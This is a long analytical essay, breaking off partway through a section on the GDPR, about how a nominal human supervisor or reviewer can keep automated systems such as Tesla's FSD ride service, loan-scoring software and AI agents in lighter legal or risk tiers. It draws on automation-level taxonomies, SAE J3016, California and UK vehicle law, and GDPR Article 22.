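# How a nominal human can keep an AI system in a lower autonomy or risk tier

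## How a person's role can set a system's tier

Driving standards, data protection law, AI legislation and the internal policies of AI companies all sort automated systems by what a person does alongside them, and usually place lighter duties on systems with more human participation. Suppose two lenders use the same software to score loan applications and reject the same applicants for the same reasons. One sends rejection letters automatically, while at the other an employee sees each result on a screen and clicks "approve" before the letter goes out. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" and gives the people affected a right to human intervention. The first lender has to comply. Because the rule depends on the person's role, the second can argue that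 its decisions are not "solely" automated and that Article 22 does not apply. Scholars disagree about whether one click is enough, and EU guidance treats a token gesture as no involvement at all.

Autonomy tiers sort systems by how independently of people they act, and often have duties attached. A role-based tier is defined by what a person does, such as supervising, approving or reviewing. A nominal human is someone whose role satisfies the wording of a rule but has little or no effect on what the system does.

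One way to test whether a person is nominal is to imagine replacing them with a script that always answers yes. If the outputs would stay the same even when the software goes wrong, the person is nominal. The test has to include those failures because a careful supervisor of a good system may go months without changing anything. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a person who watches and deliberately does not intervene is not idle, because they would have corrected a defective output. A nominal human need not be acting in bad faith. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how case-by-case approval degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, so a real reviewer can become a nominal one without any change in the job description.

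### The ten levels of automation

Ranking machines by the human's share of the work goes back to research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated vehicles with mechanical arms. An onboard computer could take over parts of the operator's job, and the designer had to choose which. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The table gives the levels in the form that later became standard, with an added column for what happens when the person does nothing.

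| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
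| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the event for reporting | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

These were aids for engineers and carried no legal duties. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken them.

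A single scale also hides which parts of the work are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. At the lender with the approving employee, the software gathers the data, computes the score and picks the outcome, all at a high level of automation, and the employee takes part only in the last step. A rule based only on that step would put this lender in the same tier as one whose staff read the bank statements themselves.

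The step from level 5 (approval) to level 6 (veto) matters most for role-based tiers. Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the kind of causal role the person has, although the scale presents it as just another increment. They call approval a "gate", since the process produces no output without the person's contribution. They call a veto a "switch", since the process produces outputs by default and the person can stop or redirect it. The person at the gate is more commonly said to be "in the loop", and the person at the switch "on the loop".

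On paper the gate gives the person more control, but whether it does in practice depends on what the person does. Suppose software proposes 100 harmful actions. An approver at level 5 looks closely at 10, catches all of them, and approves the rest, so 90 go ahead. A supervisor at level 6 looks at 80 before the veto window closes and recognises 60 of them as harmful, so 40 go ahead. These numbers are invented, but the definitions of the two levels allow them, and they make the "more autonomous" arrangement the safer one. If both people stop paying attention, all 100 actions go ahead at either level. The gate still guarantees that the system halts when nobody is there to click. That has some value, but much less than most people have in mind when they hear that a human approves every action.

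### Involvement that lowers a tier, and involvement that a tier requires

Under some rules, human involvement moves a system into a less strict tier, as with the lender's clicking employee. Other rules place the system in a strict tier whatever the person does, and require human involvement as one of that tier's duties.

Under American law, a health professional's involvement can keep medical software in a lower regulatory tier. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software from the definition of a medical device, which spares it costly review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software has to support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) treats this as an invitation to regulatory arbitrage, meaning choosing a design to avoid expensive rules. Its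 example is Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University that alerts clinicians to sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The developers worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure that it counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. This is evidence that developers design with the legal boundary in mind, but it does not show that Duke's clinicians were nominal, and they may well have checked the alerts carefully. The paper also notes that the statute depends on whether the designer intends a professional to review the output. On that wording, the software does not become a medical device just because doctors at a hospital simply follow its alerts.

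The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, its most heavily regulated class of permitted uses. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the Act's overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene, and override or disregard what the system produces. Appointing such an overseer does not take the system out of the high-risk class. A Colorado law on facial recognition similarly requires "meaningful human review" when a government agency uses the technology for decisions with legal effects on individuals. The statute defines this as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision.

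Either design can give a company a reason to use a nominal human. If human involvement lowers a system's tier, the company can avoid the cost of every duty in the heavier tier by paying one employee's wages. If the tier requires human involvement, a nominal human is only a cheap way to meet that one requirement, and the company must still meet all the others.

Failure is also worse in the tier-lowering case. A weak overseer inside a heavy tier leaves one safeguard hollow, but the documentation, testing and record-keeping that the tier may also demand remain, and a regulator has something to inspect. A weak reviewer who keeps a system out of the tier removes all of that together. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, ask what the public will learn about systems that escape the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because a human takes part, and answer that it could easily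 be "not much". (They go too far in suggesting that such systems have no GDPR protection. The regulation's general rules on personal data still bind the lender with the clicking employee.)

Requiring human involvement also has a drawback. In work on government algorithms quoted by Wilson and colleagues, the researcher Ben Green argues that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". An agency that could not defend a tool's accuracy can point to the official who signs off on it.

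### Why drafters use the human's role

Drafters still have decent reasons to write rules around the human. A person's role is easy to observe, because an inspector can see whether someone sits in the driver's seat or whether a log holds an approval for each decision. Measuring how independently software acts would take technical access and a long series of tests, and the result might change with the next update.

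The role also identifies who is responsible. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision might legitimately answer for it. But liability can also fall on a person who has none of these. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the nearest operator takes the blame and the system's makers escape it. Developers therefore have a motive to keep a person in place even when doing so does not affect the system's tier. IDx-DR, one of the few systems to give a diagnosis without a clinician's intervention, carries malpractice insurance because there is no clinician to take on the liability.

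Real supervision reduces risk. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a system, MiDAS, that identified suspected benefit fraud and imposed penalties. The magazine Government Technology reported that MiDAS operated without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and falsely accused about 20,000 residents. Crootof and colleagues give an error rate of 93 percent for the fully automatic findings and 44 percent for those with a human reviewer. The agency's own *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a slightly higher interim figure for the second group. The agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with "some level of staff involvement" and overturned 6,872 of them, or 47.5 percent.

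Findings that staff had touched were wrong about half as often as those they had not. The comparison was not controlled, since staff may have received different cases, and a process that wrongly accuses people nearly half the time is weak support for human review. The reasons for the reversals suggest where staff fell short. In 72 percent of them, the problem was quarterly wage information, which the agency had originally averaged. Even a conscientious employee working from the same averages would have had little chance of noticing the mistake.

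Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, partly explains results like these. It develops with experience, because checking takes effort and rarely finds an error when the machine is usually right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

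*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standards, warns that constant high reliability may make people complacent and less vigilant when monitoring a system. A tier based on a person's role can therefore become less protective as the technology improves, even though the tier's wording and the person's job title stay the same.

### Four forms of human participation

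A person's contribution depends on their attention, time, knowledge and authority, and on how often they take part. A rule that specifies only the person's role allows any of these to be inadequate. The one that falls short varies with the job, and four jobs recur across the fields that use role-based tiers.

A standing supervisor watches a system that runs by itself, like the driver of a car that steers and controls its own speed at Level 2 of the driving scale. The weak point in this role is the supervisor's attention. The FAA standard recommends that nobody do pure monitoring for more than 20 minutes at a stretch, since laboratory studies had found that performance declined within that time. It attributes the decline to the high mental demands of watching rather than to boredom, and reports it in experts as well as novices. The supervisor may also have too little time to act. Baum and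 Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for any supervisor to correct. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. Operators usually remain responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the work and the part they practice least.

A final reviewer receives a finished recommendation about a case, such as a loan or a benefit claim, and confirms or changes it. Attention is less of a problem because the reviewer must act on each case. The usual problems are too little time and too little authority. A reviewer with 400 files to clear in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Another may have plenty of time but need a manager's signature to change a recommendation, though not to confirm it. Colorado's definition of meaningful review covers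 training and authority but not workload, so a reviewer with 72 seconds per file could satisfy its wording.

Lack of knowledge is the most common problem for a person who approves an AI system's actions. This role is found mainly with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or sending payments, and that may pause for permission. Schemes for grading agents by autonomy use the approver to mark one of their levels. The approver sees a request to run a command and may not know what the command does, or what the agent did in the twenty steps before it. The approver may also be consulted only rarely, because the designer chooses which steps need permission. Baum and Laux observe that the same machine can require human approval for one process and not for another: a car might ask for confirmation of every lane change but choose its own route. Someone who wants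 the whole system to count as human-approved can describe it by the process that requires approval.

The holder of a leftover task does one piece of a job that software otherwise performs. Sometimes the law requires a person to do that piece. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so a system that recommends drugs needs a person to prescribe them, as Crootof and colleagues point out, even if the recommendation is never in doubt. In other cases the software cannot yet do the piece, which matters for AI companies whose safeguards depend on how much of their research is automated. Unlike the inattentive supervisor or the hurried reviewer, this person may do the work with full knowledge and great care. Their involvement is still thin because they act rarely and do only a small part of the job, while the rest runs without anyone.

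## The driver who keeps a vehicle at Level 2

A car that steers, brakes and stops at traffic lights by itself can still legally be an ordinary car if someone behind the wheel is supposed to be watching. If nobody has to watch, the same car may need a permit, tens of thousands of miles of documented testing and regular reports to the state. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines the terms for this boundary in J3016, its taxonomy of driving automation.

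### How SAE J3016 assigns a level

J3016 bases its levels on the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. The task excludes choices such as where to go and when to leave. A system's level depends on who performs each part of the task while the system is on, and on who is the fallback, who takes over after a failure or when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. Those conditions, called the operational design domain, might be dry motorways in daylight or the streets of one city.

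| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | System does one, person the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person, with some help from the system | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System, within its design conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a human could drive |

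Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the whole task while engaged.

The split at Level 2 is less clear than the table suggests. A Level 2 system may detect pedestrians and red lights and respond to them correctly on nearly every trip. It stays at Level 2 because the driver is supposed to notice whatever it misses, without a prompt. At Level 3 the driver may look away and has to respond only to a request to take over or to an obvious failure. If the software misses a lorry blocking the lane, for example, a Level 2 driver is supposed to notice it, but a Level 3 driver is not, because the system is supposed to detect obstacles without the driver watching.

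Nobody can find a car's level just by watching it drive. A car that covers 10,000 miles without an intervention might be at Level 4, or it might be a very good Level 2 car with a bored driver. J3016 therefore treats levels as assigned, not measured. The level reflects the manufacturer's design intent, meaning the division of work between person and system that the manufacturer had in mind. (EU law relies on a similar idea, "intended purpose", for AI systems.)

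J3016 does limit the manufacturer's freedom in one way. Under the standard, a feature's level depends on the intent for the production version, so it is incorrect to classify a Level 4 feature as Level 2 simply because a test driver has to supervise it on the road. But someone still has to establish what the manufacturer intends, and the manufacturer usually has the best evidence.

The standard defines terms and sets no safety requirements. A Level 4 system that drives badly is still Level 4, and a system can be Level 2 without a camera to check that the driver is awake. California's 2026 rules adopt the April 2021 edition "as may be revised", so engineers updating the definitions in a later edition could move a legal boundary in the state.

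### California's definitions

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which automated cars need a permit, and it adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an autonomous vehicle as one whose technology has the "capability" to handle the dynamic driving task "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural ...". The definition excludes vehicles whose systems "enhance safety or provide driver assistance" but cannot drive without a human controlling or monitoring them. Autonomous vehicles under this definition correspond to Levels 3, 4 and 5 of J3016.

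The word "capability" is hard to interpret. If a driver falls asleep in a Level 2 car and wakes up ten miles later, the car is physically capable of driving without monitoring. If that is enough, many cars already on sale are autonomous vehicles. If "capability" means driving unmonitored to an acceptable standard, someone has to set that standard, because the definition doesn't. The reference to J3016 avoids the problem by bringing in design intent, which leaves the classification largely to the manufacturer.

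"Autonomous mode" has a different definition. Under the DMV's testing rules, a vehicle is in this mode when technology performs the dynamic driving task "with or without a natural person actively supervising". A company can't take an autonomous vehicle out of autonomous mode by putting a watchful employee in the driver's seat, and must still report the miles and crashes. But the mode applies only to autonomous vehicles, so a company has no autonomous miles to report for a car outside that category, even if the car drives itself for long distances.

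Above Level 2 the duties are substantial. A manufacturer needs a testing permit and then a deployment permit. For an ordinary passenger car, the first application for deployment requires:

- at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads, across the conditions in which the car will operate;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, covering cybersecurity and AI safety among other subjects;
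- proof that the manufacturer can pay damages after a crash;
- data on test miles, collisions and certain braking events, plus system failures for Level 3 features or immobilised vehicles for Levels 4 and 5.

Later changes to the permitted operations can require another 25,000 test miles. To carry paying passengers, a company must also get authorisation from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, and file quarterly reports on its trips.

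None of these duties apply at Level 2. The general law on vehicle defects, negligence and advertising still applies, and so does a lighter form of federal crash reporting.

### Uber's test cars in San Francisco

In December 2016 Uber tried to use its safety drivers to stay outside an earlier version of these rules. Without the testing permit that about 20 other companies held, it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with an employee behind each wheel. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, argued that the rules covered cars able to drive without anyone controlling or monitoring them. He said Uber's cars could not yet do that, and compared them to a Tesla using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot.

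Uber's reading follows the wording of the definition quite closely. But nearly every prototype needs a supervisor, so under that reading the testing rules would have applied to almost no vehicle being tested. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, read the law as covering test vehicles that developers were working to make autonomous, even while a person had to watch them. The structure of the statute supports his reading, because its conditions for testing include a driver who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the vehicle and can take over immediately. The legislature would have had no reason to require such a driver if it thought that having one meant the vehicle was not autonomous.

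The DMV told Uber to stop on the day of the launch, and a week later it revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved the cars to Arizona. It obtained a California permit in March 2017 and resumed testing in the state, so no court ruled on its argument. Uber had more reason to avoid the reporting than the $150 permit fee, since permit holders had to disclose crashes and the times a driver took over.

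### Tesla's Level 2 ride service

Tesla makes a similar claim about a product it sells to the public. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), now sold as "FSD (Supervised)", steers, changes lanes, and handles junctions on city streets. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla's lawyers classified the city-streets feature as Level 2, listed situations it might not handle, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles, and said they expected the final release to stay at Level 2. Meanwhile, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling the public to expect full autonomy soon. The DMV accepted the classification but told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering.

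The classification became more valuable once Tesla started selling rides. In March 2025 Tesla received a charter-party carrier permit, which The Deep Dive (2025) compares to the authority that limousine companies use, and in July it began a service in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla (2025) told the CPUC that the service had completed over 40,000 rides by the end of October and that almost all had used FSD at some point, which could mean for most of the ride or only a few minutes. Tesla brands the service "Robotaxi", but in March 2026 Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, said that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", as quoted in EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

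A service can be classed as autonomous even with a driver at the wheel. According to the CPUC statement in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, autonomous vehicle authorisations cover vehicles "with or without a driver", and the commission runs separate "drivered" programmes for companies that keep an employee at the wheel. A developer of Level 4 cars must file the quarterly reports even if every car has a safety driver. Tesla also has an employee in the driver's seat but does not have to file them because it declares its system to be Level 2.

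When Tesla's other ride service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat. Tesla reports that service's crashes to the federal government as those of an automated driving system.

| | Tesla, Bay Area | Tesla, Austin at launch | Drivered autonomous service, California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee's seat | Driver's | Front passenger's | Driver's |
| Employee's role | Responsible driver | Monitor who can stop the car | Safety driver |
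| Declared class | Level 2 | Automated driving system | Automated driving system |
| State permit for automation | None needed | None needed at the time | DMV and CPUC |
| Federal crash reporting | Serious crashes | Most crashes | Most crashes |

The last row reflects a standing order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The order requires a company to report a crash involving an automated driving system even if the only harm is property damage above about $1,000. The company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system only if someone dies or needs hospital treatment, an airbag deploys, or the crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Tesla would therefore have to report a scrape with a parked van in Austin that does $3,000 of damage, but normally not the same scrape in San Francisco with FSD engaged.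 As a result, a simple count of reports would make the Bay Area service look safer.

Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that it employs remote operators in Austin and the Bay Area to support the Austin service. Its federal reports from Austin include crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. These can appear as crashes of an automated driving system, even though a human had the controls, because the federal order applies if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

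J3016 distinguishes remote driving, in which someone performs the driving task from a distance, from remote assistance, in which someone advises a car that continues to drive itself. It also allows a remote driver at Level 2. In principle, the supervisor who keeps a vehicle at Level 2 could be in another city, dealing with video delay as well as the usual difficulty of staying attentive.

### Design intent and the responsible driver

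William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that Tesla has classified FSD wrongly. They reason from J3016's rule about test vehicles that if a company is developing a feature meant to eventually drive without supervision, the supervised versions on public roads are prototypes, and the person behind the wheel is in effect a test driver. As evidence that Tesla intends this, they cite the name "Full Self-Driving" and Musk's repeated promises that the cars would drive themselves. On this view, Tesla is doing what Uber did in 2016, except that most of its test drivers are customers.

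In its October 2025 comments, Tesla argued that a Level 2 system does not make a vehicle autonomous, because the driver must actively monitor the road and intervene as necessary. The driver also decides when to switch the system on and off. Tesla added that many other manufacturers sell Level 2 systems and that drivers across the country may use them without a permit.

Both sides can cite J3016 because they disagree about which feature they are classifying. Level 2 is correct if FSD (Supervised) is a finished product that Tesla intends drivers to supervise for as long as they own it, even if the company is also developing something more ambitious, but wrong if it is an early release of a driverless system. Regularly updated software fits neither description well, because the same car can receive the supervised product one year and its unsupervised successor the next.

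The Austin service strengthens Widen and Koopman's case. Before it launched, Tesla could say that unsupervised driving was a distant goal. Now the company runs closely related software in the same car models and declares it to be an automated driving system. The Bay Area cars may still be classified correctly, since J3016 assigns levels to features, and the same code can support two features that give the person different roles. But the classification depends heavily on Tesla's declaration, and an outside engineer with full access to both cars might find no technical difference large enough to explain why they fall into separate legal classes.

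Tesla's argument from responsibility is also limited, because having to answer for a crash does not mean the driver is able to prevent one. The vehicle would be classified as Level 2 whether or not the driver could.

### The dispute over Level 2 reports

In August 2025 the CPUC opened a proceeding, R.25-08-013, to update its rules on autonomous passenger services. It included driver-assistance systems in the scope (CPUC, 2025), which gave Tesla's competitors an opportunity to comment on them.

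Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and has to file the quarterly reports, wanted Level 2 ride services to file them too. According to Tesla's reply (Tesla, 2025), the reports contain trip times and locations, miles travelled, vehicle details, wheelchair accessibility, and the particulars of each incident and traffic citation. Gizmodo reports that Tesla also does not have to provide passenger numbers or data on stoppages of more than two minutes. Waymo (2026) later asked the commission to require riders' consent before any trip in a Level 2 car, and to bar companies from calling such a service "driverless", "self-driving" or a "robotaxi". Uber also wanted a clear distinction between assisted and autonomous cars, with rules on how carriers describe them. Lyft argued that Level 2 cars should stay outside the autonomous vehicle programmes.

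Tesla was willing to accept rules on driver training, safety information and advance notice to passengers. It opposed the quarterly reports, a separate consent for each ride and new marketing rules. It argued that the reports would "conflate distinct technologies" and that existing law already prohibits misleading advertising. It also warned that the burden might discourage carriers from using systems that save lives, and said the commission could ask for data about a particular trip when needed.

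Tesla's objection that such reports would exceed the commission's authority over autonomous vehicles looks weaker than the rest. The commission regulates Tesla as a charter-party carrier, and state law allows it to "supervise and regulate every charter-party carrier of passengers". It could presumably use that power to require data from Level 2 services without calling them autonomous. Waymo also has an interest in the outcome, since equal reporting would impose costs on a competitor.

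The most useful evidence for judging whether a supervisor is nominal would be how often, and why, drivers take over from FSD. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, points out that Tesla has never published comprehensive figures on this. Waymo's proposal might not have produced them, because the quarterly reports mainly cover trips and incidents. Even the DMV now collects less of this information about autonomous vehicles. TTNews' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* says the draft of the DMV's new rules dropped annual reports on disengagements (the moments when a test driver or the system ends automated driving) and required reports on particular kinds of incident instead.

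The commission has so far left the Level 2 question open. In January 2026 its administrative law judge asked the parties about passenger consent and terms such as "robotaxi". But the proposed decision of 4 September, Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), contains no rule on Level 2 reporting, consent or marketing. It deals with companies that already hold autonomous vehicle permits, covering their exemptions, suspended permits, airport access, new vehicle designs, and public disclosure of where and when their cars operate.

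The commission appears to have adopted the decision in December. Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, reports a 5–0 vote to allow robotaxi services at airports, one of the decision's main provisions. The proposed text kept the proceeding open, so the commission could still write rules for Level 2 services. For now, the new disclosure duties apply to companies operating above Level 2 but not to Tesla's Bay Area service.

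### How well drivers supervise

Tesla told the commission that the driver is "the primary safeguard", and its case depends on that claim. Federal investigations of Autopilot, the company's older and simpler Level 2 system, give the best evidence of how well drivers perform that role.

In 2022 NHTSA reported on a group of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles and other stationary objects at crash scenes. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Detailed data from 11 of the crashes showed that none of the drivers had taken evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision. In all 11, the car had recorded the driver's hands on the wheel, so the drivers were supervising by Autopilot's measure.

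The agency closed that investigation in April 2024 after examining 956 crashes. It found that 467 fit recognisable patterns, including 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver should have had time to avoid. In 109 of these, the agency had enough data to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. It estimated at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with at least ten seconds. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 440 feet in five seconds.

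NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. By then, Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks. The agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked, partly because some cars had crashed after receiving it.

Crash data like these cannot show how often supervisors succeed, because a driver who brakes in time produces no crash and no report. The sample therefore consists almost entirely of failures. The data do show that a driver can pass the system's test of attention and still miss something that had been in plain view for several seconds.

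With FSD, the driver may have too little time to intervene even when paying attention. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or turning into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some of these manoeuvres gave the driver little warning. A driver who has watched the car stop at a hundred red lights has a second or two to recognise that it won't stop at the next.

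Tesla's own figures are much more favourable. The company told the CPUC that it recorded one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, compared with about one every 702,000 miles for American drivers in general. The comparison is poor because drivers use assistance more on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Electrek also notes criticism that Tesla counts only crashes severe enough to trigger airbags or seatbelt pretensioners. The figures also do not separate the software's contribution from the driver's.

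Tesla's Bay Area drivers may well supervise better than its customers do. They are employees, and the company says it trains them in the classroom and on the road and audits them afterwards. FSD also shuts itself off for the rest of the drive if the driver does not show enough attention.

One incident suggests that having a driver on board helps. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the requests overwhelmed the staff. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, not all of them at dark signals. Tesla said that its cars completed every ride that day without interruption. It did not say how many were in the area, or whether the drivers or FSD handled the junctions, but the obvious explanation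 is that a person in the car could drive on.

### Where the blame goes

When supervision fails at Level 2, the driver easily becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", because the level's definition makes the driver responsible for noticing whatever the system misses.

The clearest case came after Uber's move to Arizona. In March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone.

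The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators, and failure to address automation complacency. Prosecutors, however, decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

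Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job and she could probably have prevented the death by doing it. But Uber had designed a job in which she sat alone for hours watching a car that made few mistakes, and it relied on her as the last safeguard. Uber was also better placed than she was to know how badly people do such work.

Civil juries can divide the blame more finely. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault.

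In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

If the verdict stands, it weakens one motive for keeping a nominal supervisor, because a company could no longer assume that the responsible driver would bear all the liability for a crash. But the verdict does not change the system's level or the duties that come with it. The damages award also came six years after a death, whereas a safety case would be reviewed before the car is on the road.

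### The United Kingdom's test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also draws its line at human monitoring, but a minister decides whether to authorise vehicles designed to travel without it. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". Before authorisation, a vehicle must pass a self-driving test, which requires that it be designed to travel autonomously and able to do so safely and legally. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

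Once a vehicle is authorised, a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", becomes responsible for how it behaves, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences while the system is engaged. Without authorisation, that person is still the driver, whatever the manufacturer has said about the software. A company that wants to tell its customers they may look away therefore has a strong reason to seek authorisation. To get it, the company must satisfy the state that the vehicle drives safely and legally, as well as declare an intention.

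The Act also makes it an offence for companies to use protected terms for unauthorised vehicles, or to otherwise market them in ways likely to confuse people about whether the vehicles can drive themselves. Waymo and Uber asked for something similar in California.

A nominal supervisor can still keep a car outside the scheme. A manufacturer that sells a Level 2 system and describes it carefully needs no authorisation, and its customers remain liable as drivers even if most of them have stopped paying attention. The Act goes somewhat further for passenger services. Its permits cover vehicles being trialled to develop autonomous ones as well as vehicles that already drive themselves, so a prototype with a safety driver can still qualify. However, the permit is mainly a way to operate without complying with taxi and bus law, and a company can instead apply for a minicab licence and run its supervised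 cars as ordinary minicabs.

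## The reviewer who keeps a decision from being "solely automated"

A loan refusal can stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR because someone signs it, much as a supervised car stays outside the heavier driving rules because someone is supposed to be watching the road. Courts and data protection regulators have examined the signature more closely than California has examined the driver, and they have sometimes concluded that it does not keep the decision outside Article 22.

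### What Article 22 covers

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision about a person, the decision must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

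The court reads "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. But software that only applies a fixed rule that a person has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, makes no decision of its own, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. *Key findings*, part of the ICO's work on recruitment, puts "kill questions" in the same group, such as a yes-or-no question about whether the applicant may legally work in the UK.

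A reviewer can keep the second condition from being met. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), from the law blog Data Protection Report, summarised European and British guidance under which reviewers must check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. Read literally, though, "solely" would let any human contribution take a decision outside the article, and an older ICO page, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, defined the word as "totally automated".

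The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right, so it binds a company even if nobody complains. The table shows what depends on it.

| | Solely automated decision | Decision with meaningful human involvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the GDPR allows it | If necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent | On any of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds |
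| Human intervention, a hearing for the person's view, and a way to contest the result | Required | Not required by Article 22 |
| Notice of automated decision-making, with information about its logic and consequences | Required | Generally not required |
| Sensitive data, such as health records | Only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | General limits on sensitive data |
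| Fairness, accuracy, and access to one's own data | Required | Required |

The duty to give information about the logic is fairly demanding. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

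### What the signature changes

Suppose a lender's software gives an applicant a score of 410, below the cut-off of 500. Her score is low because her file contains a stranger's unpaid debt. If the software sends the refusal by itself, the lender needs one of the three permitted grounds. The lender also has to tell her that it uses automated decisions, explain how they work, and let her put her case to a person who can change the result.

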